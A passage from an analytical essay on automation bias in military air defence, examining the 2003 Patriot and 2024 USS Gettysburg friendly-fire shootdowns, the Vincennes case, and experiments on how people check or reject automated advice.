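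Riggs's unnamed Army sources said the track on 2 April looked different from the earlier false ones. It had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on the battery itself, and the display indicated that several batteries were tracking it. An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

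The table sets both cases against the conditions for substantive oversight.

| Condition | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Information the computer had not used | Very little, through a voice relay | Reports from other batteries, probably affected by the same interference |
| Time | About a minute, or under 10 seconds on Hawley's figure | Seconds |
| Knowledge of system health | No sign that the jet's transponder was dead | False tracks known, but the director overlooked or did not know the firing mode |
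| Skill | Little practice with false alarms | Some experience of false tracks, but not of one this convincing |
| Authority to refuse | Yes, since the rules permitted the shot but did not require it | Yes for the director; the battery was acting on an order |
| Alternative to firing | Wait, and risk being hit | Stay on standby, and risk the troops below |

The crew that shot down the Tornado made a check but still came close to rubber-stamping the system's label. It had the authority to refuse, but it lacked independent information and the training to suspect the label. The lack of training seems more important, because even with a full data link, the crew might never have looked for a friendly aircraft.

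In the F/A-18 case, the director intended to look again and so was not simply rubber-stamping the system's output. The decisive problem was that the director did not fully understand what the order would do. Better information about the track would have helped only if it had arrived before the launchers were ready.

An Army board of inquiry nevertheless recommended that a general formally reprimand the director for failing to abort the engagement after launch, reasoning that there had been enough evidence at the time to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, which means judging a decision by what became clear only afterwards. The signs that the missile was false stand out once investigators know that it was, but the director saw them alongside matching reports from two batteries, after the Army had spent years teaching its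 crews to trust the system.

The timing supports Hawley. White's father, citing Navy officials, told reporters that the missiles destroyed his son's jet less than 10 seconds after his son radioed that he saw the launches. The director would have had roughly that long to realise that the battery had fired, doubt the track and order an abort. Hawley's objection is weaker against criticism of the order itself, because a tactical director ought to know which mode the batteries are in. But standby was an improvised safeguard, at most 11 days old, and it had given a routine order a new and dangerous effect. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the board's recommendation apparently had no effect.

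### Two out of eleven

The two friendly jets were among 11 targets that US Patriot units engaged during the invasion, which gives the often-quoted rate of 18%. This is the share of engagements that hit a friendly aircraft. It does not measure the share of friendly aircraft Patriot detected that were shot down, or how often crews approved a wrong label.

The rate is also imprecise because there were so few engagements. If we treat them as a random sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 48%. Ding reports 25%, or three out of 12, by including an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and damaged its radar, but Patriot launched nothing, so Ding's figure counts dangerous encounters rather than shots.

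The risk per flight looks tiny, at two shootdowns in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board noted that with 60 Patriot units deployed, there may have been millions of occasions when one observed a friendly aircraft. Even a very small chance of error each time could produce a few deaths. Both ways of counting are correct. The risk per flight matters to a pilot planning a flight, but a commander deciding whether to trust a Patriot launch would look at the 18%.

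Neither rate shows what share of wrong labels the crews rejected. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200 and crews could have fired at each, firing at two would mean they rejected 99%. But some tracks may have vanished before anyone had to decide, and others may have appeared while no launcher could fire, so the true share is unknown.

### Was the problem trust?

The 18% rate led Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air-defence branch, to ask the Army Research Laboratory for an assessment. Vane worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation", and described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 2004 Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people around the air-defence school at Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

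The team traced the crews' behaviour to decisions that others had made years earlier. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without finding out whether people could do it. Training courses did not include what operational tests had revealed about misclassified tracks. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged a culture of trusting it without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. In automatic mode, the control logic gave operators few chances to intervene. Hawley concluded that the crews showed automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence or to miss what it omits.

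Vane had named the problem before the study began, and the team set out to explain how the Army had got into this position rather than examine what each operator did. Its work therefore can't show how much trust, compared with missing information, contributed to either shootdown. But two other pieces of evidence support Hawley's wider diagnosis. He had warned against relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. And his team later observed a field test of upgraded Patriot software in which crews again fired on friendly aircraft, this time simulated ones. Tracks were again dropped or mismatched, and network connections were lost.

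Misplaced trust describes the two cases better than lack of vigilance does. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the symbol, interrogated the track and fired quickly enough to have stopped a real missile. Paying more attention to the same screen would probably not have changed the outcome, because the crew had almost no evidence in front of it that the track wasn't a missile and would have had to look for some elsewhere.

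The Defense Science Board gave missing information more weight. It identified three shortfalls: the poor performance of Mode 4, the lack of a shared air picture, and a largely automatic way of operating that did not suit airspace with many friendly aircraft. It wrote that a battery could be "very much alone", and that in some cases even the connection to battalion headquarters was weak. The board wanted better links and more operator control. It also judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles, with eight of nine engagements confirmed as successes and the ninth probable.

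More operator control could put some of that success at risk because approval takes time. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told SpaceNews that operators could have more control without adding much delay. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, worried that big changes in planning could slow future operations, and said Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in the war. The two positions are compatible if the extra checks apply only to suspected aircraft, not to ballistic missiles.

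Ding doubts that better operators would have made much difference. He argues that faulty identification left even a skilled crew with too little time and information to overrule the computer, and that the Army and Raytheon should have involved operators much earlier in the design. His argument fits the order that led to the firing on White, where the control system gave a routine command a lethal effect, but it is weaker for the false tracks, because other crews held back.

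On the night White died, according to Riggs's sources, a battery about 100 miles further south saw the label on the other F/A-18's track change from unknown to ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers had more time and waited to examine the flight data, and the jet survived. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with the command centre. It had the authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

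The southern battery used its extra time to tell a jet from a missile, whereas the isolated battery may only have become more reluctant to shoot. Fifteen simultaneous missiles were implausible in a war in which Patriot engaged nine in a month, and sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. But a crew that no longer trusted its screen would probably have ignored a real missile too.

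## Why do crews trust the picture after part of it has failed?

By the end of the invasion of Iraq, at least one Patriot crew no longer believed its screen. The crew of the American cruiser Gettysburg made the opposite mistake in December 2024. It fired two missiles at friendly jets coming in to land, partly because the people on watch believed their identification equipment and data link were working, though both had been failing for weeks.

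The cruiser Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking ships with missiles and drones. Gettysburg ran air and missile defence for the carrier and all its escorts using Aegis, a highly automated system that links a warship's radar, identification equipment and missiles. Like Patriot's computer, Aegis follows rules that engineers wrote rather than learning from data.

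### The night of 21 December

The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote it at length. The investigators put the shots at 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. Zulu (Greenwich time) on 21 December, which was nearly 2:30 a.m. on the 22nd in the Red Sea. All times below are Zulu.

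That evening the strike group launched its first attack on the Houthis. According to the timeline in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's study of the redacted report, Gettysburg reported losing Link 16 at 6:15 p.m., two minutes before the strike aircraft took off. Within minutes of takeoff, an E-2D Hawkeye, the carrier's radar plane, reported three possible cruise missiles. The Houthis had responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defense and refueling. Gettysburg's captain later told investigators that this had surprised him and he had called his superiors about it.

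The group faced real danger: TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* cites a US official as saying it shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Link 16 came back just after 9 p.m. By 11 p.m. most of the aircraft had landed, but a few defenders and tankers were still in the air.

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes several things that then happened at about the same time. A new watch was taking over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew directs combat. A helicopter was landing on Gettysburg, and the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage for it. The ship's IFF malfunctioned, and so did the Hawkeye's radar, which might otherwise have filled the gap.

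Two F/A-18F jets returning to the carrier appeared on Gettysburg's screens as "unknown". Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the team took the two tracks for cruise missiles. According to Shukla's timeline, the ship detected them at 11:23 p.m., announced about a minute later that it was engaging, and fired at one jet, then at the second roughly 40 seconds later.

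The first jet was flying at 300 knots, passing 2,000 feet, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its two-man crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone. It then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet, about five nautical miles behind, lit the afterburners and kept flying. The missile fired at them passed one or two plane-lengths behind after its motor burned out. Rescuers recovered both men who had ejected. Gettysburg had also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

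Aboard the carrier, the strike group's lawyer noticed at 11:25 that a supposed missile now had "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer overseeing the battle for the admiral gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

Only an almost immediate order could have prevented the second launch, but a slower one could still have protected the third aircraft. During those minutes, that aircraft's safety depended on the cruiser's crew choosing not to fire.

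### Faults that come and go

Gettysburg's IFF failed in several ways. Crew members told investigators that old replies stayed on the display and that replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted mode, sometimes did not appear. Replies also failed to match up with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft.

Shukla reports that the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours the crew had to reset the IFF five times, and nobody reported this to the strike group, although standing orders required every ship to have a fully working IFF.

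A complete failure of the IFF would have been easier to notice, because every friendly aircraft would have stopped answering and somebody would probably have asked why. With an intermittent fault, most aircraft still have the right label, and a reset appears to solve the problem. After dozens of resets, a crew may come to see the next one as routine. This is an inference about Gettysburg, but it would help explain why nobody reported the last five resets.

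Knowledge of the faults also stayed with the people who had dealt with them. A logbook entry does little to warn someone who has just sat down at a normal-looking display. TWZ reports that the sailors on duty during the shootdown did not know the IFF wasn't working. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both the IFF and Link 16 were working.

The Link 16 outage ended more than two hours before the shots, which makes it less important. But a working link can still lack data the crew needs. Each Link 16 user sends out messages, called PPLI, that give its own position and identity, and the investigators listed a "Link 16 PPLI issue" among the ship's deficiencies. A sailor who saw that the link was back could reasonably have expected friendly jets to identify themselves on it.

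Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it in early 2025, before the Navy released its report, and relied on unnamed sources. According to Eyer, at least one operator did get a correct Mode 5 reply from the jet. He says the ship then shut down much of its radar for the helicopter and lost the jet's track, along with the correct identification. When the ship detected the jet again, someone identified it as a missile.

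Eyer also says that another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer. CEC was down as well, and the ship had not reported that either. Eyer blames software for holding up PPLI messages, but this is hard to reconcile with a report he passes on that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all. In that case there would have been no message to hold up.

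### What a missing reply is worth

How much a missing IFF reply reveals depends on how often friends fail to answer, and that figure changes when the equipment breaks.

In an invented example, a ship's crew watches 1,000 tracks in a recovery pattern, the airspace where jets line up to land. Of these, 900 are friendly and 100 are enemy missiles, which never answer IFF queries. While the IFF works, friends fail to answer 2% of the time, so 18 friends and 100 missiles are silent. A silent track then has an 18 in 118 chance of being friendly, or about 15%.

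Now suppose the IFF is failing and friends are silent half the time. There are still 100 silent enemies but now 450 silent friends, so the chance that a silent track is friendly is 450 in 550, or about 82%. The operator sees a track with no reply in both cases.

In general, if p is the share of tracks that are friendly and s is the share of friends that fail to answer, then

P(friendly, given silence) = ps / (ps + 1 − p)

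An operator who doesn't know that s has risen from 2% to 50% will still believe the 15% figure. Their reasoning is sound but uses an out-of-date number. Telling them to think harder or be more sceptical would not help much, because nothing about the individual track shows the error.

The crew's belief about p matters just as much. Gettysburg's observers thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, so they would have expected few friends among the remaining tracks. The table shows what an operator in the invented example would conclude from silence under different beliefs about p.

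| Operator's belief about the tracks | Believes the IFF works (2% of friends silent) | Knows the IFF is failing (50% silent) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% are friendly | 15% chance of a friend | 82% |
| 10% are friendly | 0.2% | 5% |

Knowing about the fault is not enough if the operator also believes that almost no friendly aircraft are still flying. A warning light on the IFF might not have saved the jet, because the crew also needed to know which aircraft were still due back.

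Even an 82% chance that the jet is friendly may not justify holding fire. A missile that hits a cruiser could kill far more people than the two in a jet. If wrongly holding fire would do nine times as much harm as shooting down a friend, the rule given earlier implies that the crew should hold fire only when that chance is above 90%.

Suppose the operator then finds that the track is slow, and suppose slow tracks are five times as common among friends as among missiles. For an operator who knows the IFF is failing, the chance that the track is a friend rises from 82% to 96%, and holding fire becomes the better choice. For an operator who thinks the IFF works, the chance rises only from 15% to 47%. In this example, the crew needs both the speed and the knowledge that the IFF is unreliable to reach that decision.

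Interrogating the track again may not help either. If each reply failed independently half the time, three silences in a row would lower the chance that the track is a friend from 82% to 53%. But if the fault lasts for several minutes, the second and third silences have the same cause as the first, so the chance stays at 82% even as the operator grows more confident that the track is hostile.

The strike group treated silence from superiors in a similar way. It used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander acts unless a superior objects. Gettysburg announced the engagement by radio, and no effective objection came. That silence would have been reassuring only if the admiral's staff had been following the track and had known about the cruiser's faults, and Shukla says they did not know about the IFF problems. He argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems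 all work, and he thinks the group needed tighter procedures because of its known faults.

### Was the captain at fault?

The investigators called the captain's decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a version in which they also found it "neither reasonable nor prudent". They wrote that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

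There is a good case for this view. The IFF faults were in the ship's logbook, and a captain is responsible for making sure the next watch knows about them. The investigators said he had "the ability to have understood and mitigated" both the faulty equipment and his crew's lack of proficiency. He had also called his superiors about the extra jets that commanders had kept in the air, so he had reason to ask whether all of them were back. And a jet at 300 knots and 2,000 feet is slower and higher than an anti-ship cruise missile would usually be near its target. The descent towards the ships was a weaker clue, since a missile and a landing jet would both do that.

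Much of the evidence that the failure was organisational comes from the same investigators. They wrote that the captain was constrained by earlier decisions "both in and beyond his control", that he had "low situational awareness", and that his team "was unable to help him regain it". They also wrote that the shootdown "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (people speaking up firmly when they think a decision is wrong), and a lack of cohesion across the group as contributing causes, but does not list the captain's judgment.

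Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned exercise from ten days to two. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the strike, and Shukla reports that they had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters. Many in the combat information center did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

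A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board", and the Navy has since paid for software repairs and retraining. Eyer claims that the Navy delivered Gettysburg's software with known faults and did not tell the crew. The public findings don't confirm that, but if it is true, the captain could have known that his IFF was unreliable without knowing why or how unreliable it was.

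Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, and that an accurate assessment would have led to more questioning and better backup. Task & Purpose reports that investigators also thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot.

Much of the disagreement is over the phrase "information available". The investigators had months to gather what different people knew. The lawyer on the carrier saw friendly symbols, the approach controllers had heard from the pilot, and the previous watch knew about the resets. The captain had about a minute after the ship detected the tracks, and nobody had combined this information for him. The strike group as a whole clearly had enough information to save the jet, but it is less clear that the captain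 did when he decided to fire. Part of the judgment against him may therefore rest on hindsight, as Hawley thought the Army's treatment of the Patriot director did.

The captain still bears some responsibility, because it was partly his job to arrange for information to reach the decision-maker. But a more careful captain with the same equipment, briefing and crew would still have run a high risk of making the same mistake. The organisational explanation is more useful for preventing another shootdown, since replacing one officer wouldn't fix the faults on the other ships.

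The Navy has not said how it divided the blame. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators found fault throughout the chain of command, including overreliance on the ship's technology, but blamed the captain most. He left the ship in January 2025. TWZ says the Navy relieved him, while Eyer says the captain left in an ordinary change of command and was not fired.

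### Vincennes, where the data were right

Even if over-reliance on technology was the problem, an earlier disaster on another Aegis cruiser is evidence against a general rule that crews should rely more on their own judgment.

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

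Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily at about 380 knots. Yet in the last minutes before the launch, crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. Fogarty's team attributed the false reports to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who expected an attack unconsciously fitted the data to that expectation.

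A change in the airliner's track number may also have misled the crew. Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, while the frigate Sides, also tracking it, had labelled it 4131. When the data link merged the two tracks, the airliner kept 4131, and 4474 was later reassigned to a US Navy aircraft descending far away over the Gulf of Oman. Analysts later noted that the captain asked what 4474 was doing. Anyone who looked up that number would have read out a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft. This may not have caused the false reports, and it would not explain all of them, but it makes the crew's error look less like pure imagination.

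IFF caused a similar confusion. The airliner was sending a civilian code, but an operator reported a military one associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators believed that the operator had left the interrogator pointed at the airport and picked up a different aircraft there. To read either the altitude or the code correctly, operators had to check that the number on the screen belonged to the aircraft they were tracking.

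The Vincennes crew did look for outside information. One sailor checked a list of scheduled flights but missed Flight 655, which was running late. An officer warned the captain that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and the ship's system had the right altitude, but the captain still fired.

More freedom to override the system would not have helped on Vincennes, where people had already replaced correct data with a false story. More trust in the display would have helped there but made matters worse on Gettysburg. Both crews needed to know which parts of the picture to trust at that moment. Sailors on Gettysburg needed to know that a missing IFF reply meant little, and those on Vincennes needed to read the altitude again under the current track number.

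The comparison is limited because Vincennes was in a gunfight, its crew had only minutes to decide, and its large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, a sailor had to compare successive readings on a small screen. Better human judgment might have saved the airliner, but only if it included reading the instruments accurately.

### Kuwait and Hormuz in 2026

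Two recent friendly-fire cases may eventually add to this evidence. In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, confirms the losses but gives no cause, so it is unclear whether an IFF set failed, a warning didn't reach the right people or somebody misread a correct display.

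On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected and survived. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that US Central Command preliminarily attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. Iran's armed forces said the other aircraft was also an F-16, but a semi-official Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account. Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. Central Command is still investigating, and did not explain in its first statement why the other crew chose that target or whether any of that crew's equipment had failed.

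## How well do people check automated advice?

Experiments, unlike accidents, can show how often crews catch a wrong recommendation, because the researcher decides when the aid will be wrong. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s, mostly with students at desktop simulators and, more recently, with volunteers from online panels.

### Omission and commission

Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem that the aid did not report, and commission errors, in which they follow its wrong advice.

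Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified aircraft simulation on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. Skitka told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

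| What the aid did | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 94% | 82% |
| Missed a real event | 6 | 59% | 97% |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 35% | No instruction to follow |
| All events | 100 | 89% | 84% |

The aid improved people's performance overall but made them much worse at handling the events it got wrong. They followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none.

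When Skitka asked participants afterwards, they estimated that the aid had been right about 82% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions. The true figure was 94% for each, so a belief that the aid was infallible doesn't explain their behaviour. A sceptical answer on a questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that someone checks an aid's advice.

The same figures can be used to estimate how often the aid could be wrong before people were better off without it. The aid raised their accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered their accuracy by about 52 points when it was wrong. If they had kept behaving the same way, the advantage would have disappeared once the aid was wrong in 13 / (13 + 52), or 20%, of events, up from the actual 12%. This estimate is rough because Skitka scored some events more leniently than others, but it suggests that a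 modest, unnoticed loss of reliability could make a useful aid harmful.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and people working alone in how often they followed wrong instructions. Half the crews were pairs, in which a co-pilot also watched the screen while doing arithmetic. On average, the crews followed 54% of the wrong instructions. This finding is relevant to a Patriot shelter or a ship's combat information center, where several people may share one display.

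Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming cues that were never there. An operator who sincerely reports having checked may therefore be mistaken, much as the Vincennes crew remembered a descent that the ship's recordings did not show.

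### Advice about weapons and targets

The students in Skitka's study could read the right answer off a gauge. A military operator more often has to weigh the aid's advice against information the aid doesn't have. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied this kind of decision for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight.

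In one experiment, 64 engineering students had to choose which missile to send against a newly discovered target. Each student did this once alone and once with an aid that ranked three candidates. For half of the students, the scenario included intelligence that the aid's algorithm could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

The students decided faster with the ranking, but not significantly more accurately. They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right, yet took no longer to decide. Many of them therefore probably never paused to consider the conflict. They had made only one scored decision with the aid, after an hour and a half of training, so long experience of good advice can't explain why they followed the ranking.

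The experiment was simple, with paper printouts in a classroom and fellow students holding stopwatches. Cummings and Guerlain still thought the risk was serious enough to leave recommendations out of their next prototype, which would list the missiles able to reach a target and let the operator choose.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested many more people on a task closer to the Patriot crew's. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience with AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

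Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to levels of knowledge, so some other difference between the groups may explain the pattern. If the pattern holds for armed forces, an army that gives many people a short introduction to an AI aid may move them from mild distrust into the group most likely to defer to it.

Rejecting advice can also take more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people compared values that an AI had extracted from company emissions reports with the original tables, and either accepted each value or flagged it as incorrect. Those who had to correct the values they flagged accepted more wrong ones. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than its supporters did. A crew that refuses a recommendation usually has to find another way to deal with the threat, and perhaps justify the refusal to headquarters, which is more work than typing in a number.

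### Why people check less than they could

People have limited attention, and an aid lets them turn it to other tasks. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, meaning insufficient monitoring of an automated system. They concluded that both arise largely from where people direct their attention. They found complacency in both experts and beginners when other tasks competed with monitoring.

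Manzey's laboratory in Berlin observed how people checked automated advice by recording every mouse click. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. To confirm a diagnosis, they usually had to click open two to four hidden readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. In earlier experiments with this simulator, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not opened all the readings they needed.

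In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that some people who opened the readings saw that they contradicted the aid's diagnosis but gave them less weight than the diagnosis. Others looked at the readings without taking them in. A log showing that an operator opened the right window is better evidence of checking than an approval alone, but it doesn't prove that the operator understood what the window showed.

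People also have less reason to look when errors are rare. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulator while an automated routine watched for engine faults. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine stayed equally reliable throughout caught far fewer of its failures than people whose routine alternated between more and less reliable periods. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures efficiently in both conditions.

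Some of this neglect may be sensible. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator who seldom checks a reliable system isn't complacent unless they check less often than they should. Suppose missing an error is 100 times as bad as spending the effort on one check, and a check always finds the error. Checking is then worthwhile only if the aid is wrong more than 1% of the time. An operator whose aid is wrong 0.2% of the time can reasonably skip most checks. If a damaged sensor raises the error rate to 10% and nothing on the screen changes, skipping them becomes dangerous.

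This defence is weaker for Skitka's students. Their aid was wrong in 12 of 100 events, and they could check it by glancing at another part of the screen. But they were also tracking a target with a joystick, so even a glance took some attention away from that task.

People find it harder to take over from an aid that has been doing more of the work. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students managed the life-support system either by hand or with one of three aids. The simplest aid only diagnosed the fault. Another also listed the necessary repairs, and the most automated one carried them out once the student approved. All three aids improved performance and reduced workload. When the students later had to manage without help, problems appeared among those who had used the most automated aid.

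Hawley and colleagues describe two ways supervising automation can cause such trouble. Operators may lose track of what each object is doing and where it is heading in the next minute, or they may lose skills they no longer practise. A laboratory session can reproduce the first problem but is too short to show how much skill a trained operator loses over a year of watching the computer. The difference in Berlin may therefore understate the problem for a crew that rarely works by hand.

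It is less clear whether more automation also makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. It made no difference in Manzey and colleagues' experiment. But in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) found that wrong information hurt pilots' performance in dealing with ice on the wings or tail more when the aid also told them what to do than when it only told them where the ice was. The pilots did better with an aid than without one when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. The two experiments may differ because even the simplest aid in Manzey's gave students a finished diagnosis, which left them little to work out for themselves.

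### Deadlines, hidden faults and missing data

Few of these experiments varied the conditions that matter most under degraded communications. Of those conditions, time pressure has been studied most. In *Effects of Time Pressure*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave 16 people, mostly students, five minutes to match missiles to missions. They could match them by hand or ask the computer for a plan that obeyed the fixed rules but was usually not the best available. In one version, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities. The odds of using the computer were then about twice as high, although with so few people the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4.

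Performance did not fall significantly, so relying on the computer may have been a good response. But the computer never proposed an invalid plan, so the experiment did not test whether people under pressure fail to notice bad advice. The deadline also tightened when the orders changed, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the computer but had felt too rushed to think of it.

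Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2022), in a paper subtitled *The Impact of Time Pressure*, tested an aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage. When the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, the shorter limit reduced accuracy about as much as it did for people with no aid. Even with the longer limit, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. More time would have helped these people, but not enough for them to use the advice well.

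The Air Force thesis *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002) describes the experiment closest to a military control station. Daly tested 40 Air Force officers and officer trainees on a simulator for directing fighters from AWACS radar aircraft. The system recommended where to send each aircraft. Participants could accept a recommendation with one click or direct the aircraft themselves, which took at least three.

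Half of the participants read that an enemy attack on the system had left its recommendations in doubt. Within each group, half had to deal with about two and a half times as many aircraft as the rest. Participants who trusted the system more used its recommendations more, but the results suggest that trust had less effect on use when the workload was heavy. However, each combination of briefing and workload had only about ten people, and Daly counted how many recommendations they accepted but did not measure how many wrong ones they caught.

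Daly also warned the participants, but a crew with a failing sensor may get no warning. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, Munjal Desai and colleagues (2013) came closer to that situation by having people supervise a robot whose reliability dropped partway through its run. They found that trust changed more slowly than the robot's performance. If an aid fails and recovers, as Gettysburg's IFF did, an operator might keep trusting it for some time after it breaks and then doubt it after it is working again.

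In all these experiments, participants who doubted the aid could still check the gauge, the image or the map. The largest gap in the research is that no published experiment appears to have secretly removed that data during a military identification task and measured how people's approvals changed. It also seems that no one has combined such a loss with a tight deadline and an unannounced fall in the aid's reliability, which a crew with jammed communications may face together.

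It is therefore unknown whether people would notice the loss and refuse, ask for help or wait, or whether they would keep approving at the usual rate. Researchers could test this in a setup like the Berlin simulator by blanking the hidden readings halfway through a session and timing how long each person took to notice, though anyone who had stopped opening the readings would never notice.

### Rejecting good advice

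Operators also err when they ignore sound advice, and a damaged system can encourage this. After its false tracks in 2003, one Patriot battery stopped acting on anything its screen showed. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, found a milder version among nearly 275 students who looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. The students tended to rely on themselves even when the aid did better, and they were more likely to reject good help from a machine than from a person. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that people expect automation to be almost perfect, so its mistakes stand out.

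Manzey and colleagues' second experiment likewise found that failures affected people more strongly than a good record did. Distrust therefore develops easily and takes a long time to repair. It may also protect people, since those who had experienced a failure during training were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis later.

Earlier research had also found that false alarms and missed events affect people differently. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) used a simulated drone task to examine whether this is because some errors are more noticeable or because they damage trust more. In general, false alarms make people slower to act when the aid raises an alarm, while misses make them less willing to relax when it is silent. A crew would therefore tend to ignore warnings if interference filled its screen with false missiles. If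 a dead sensor let aircraft through unreported, the crew would tend to watch the raw data, but only if it learned of the misses.

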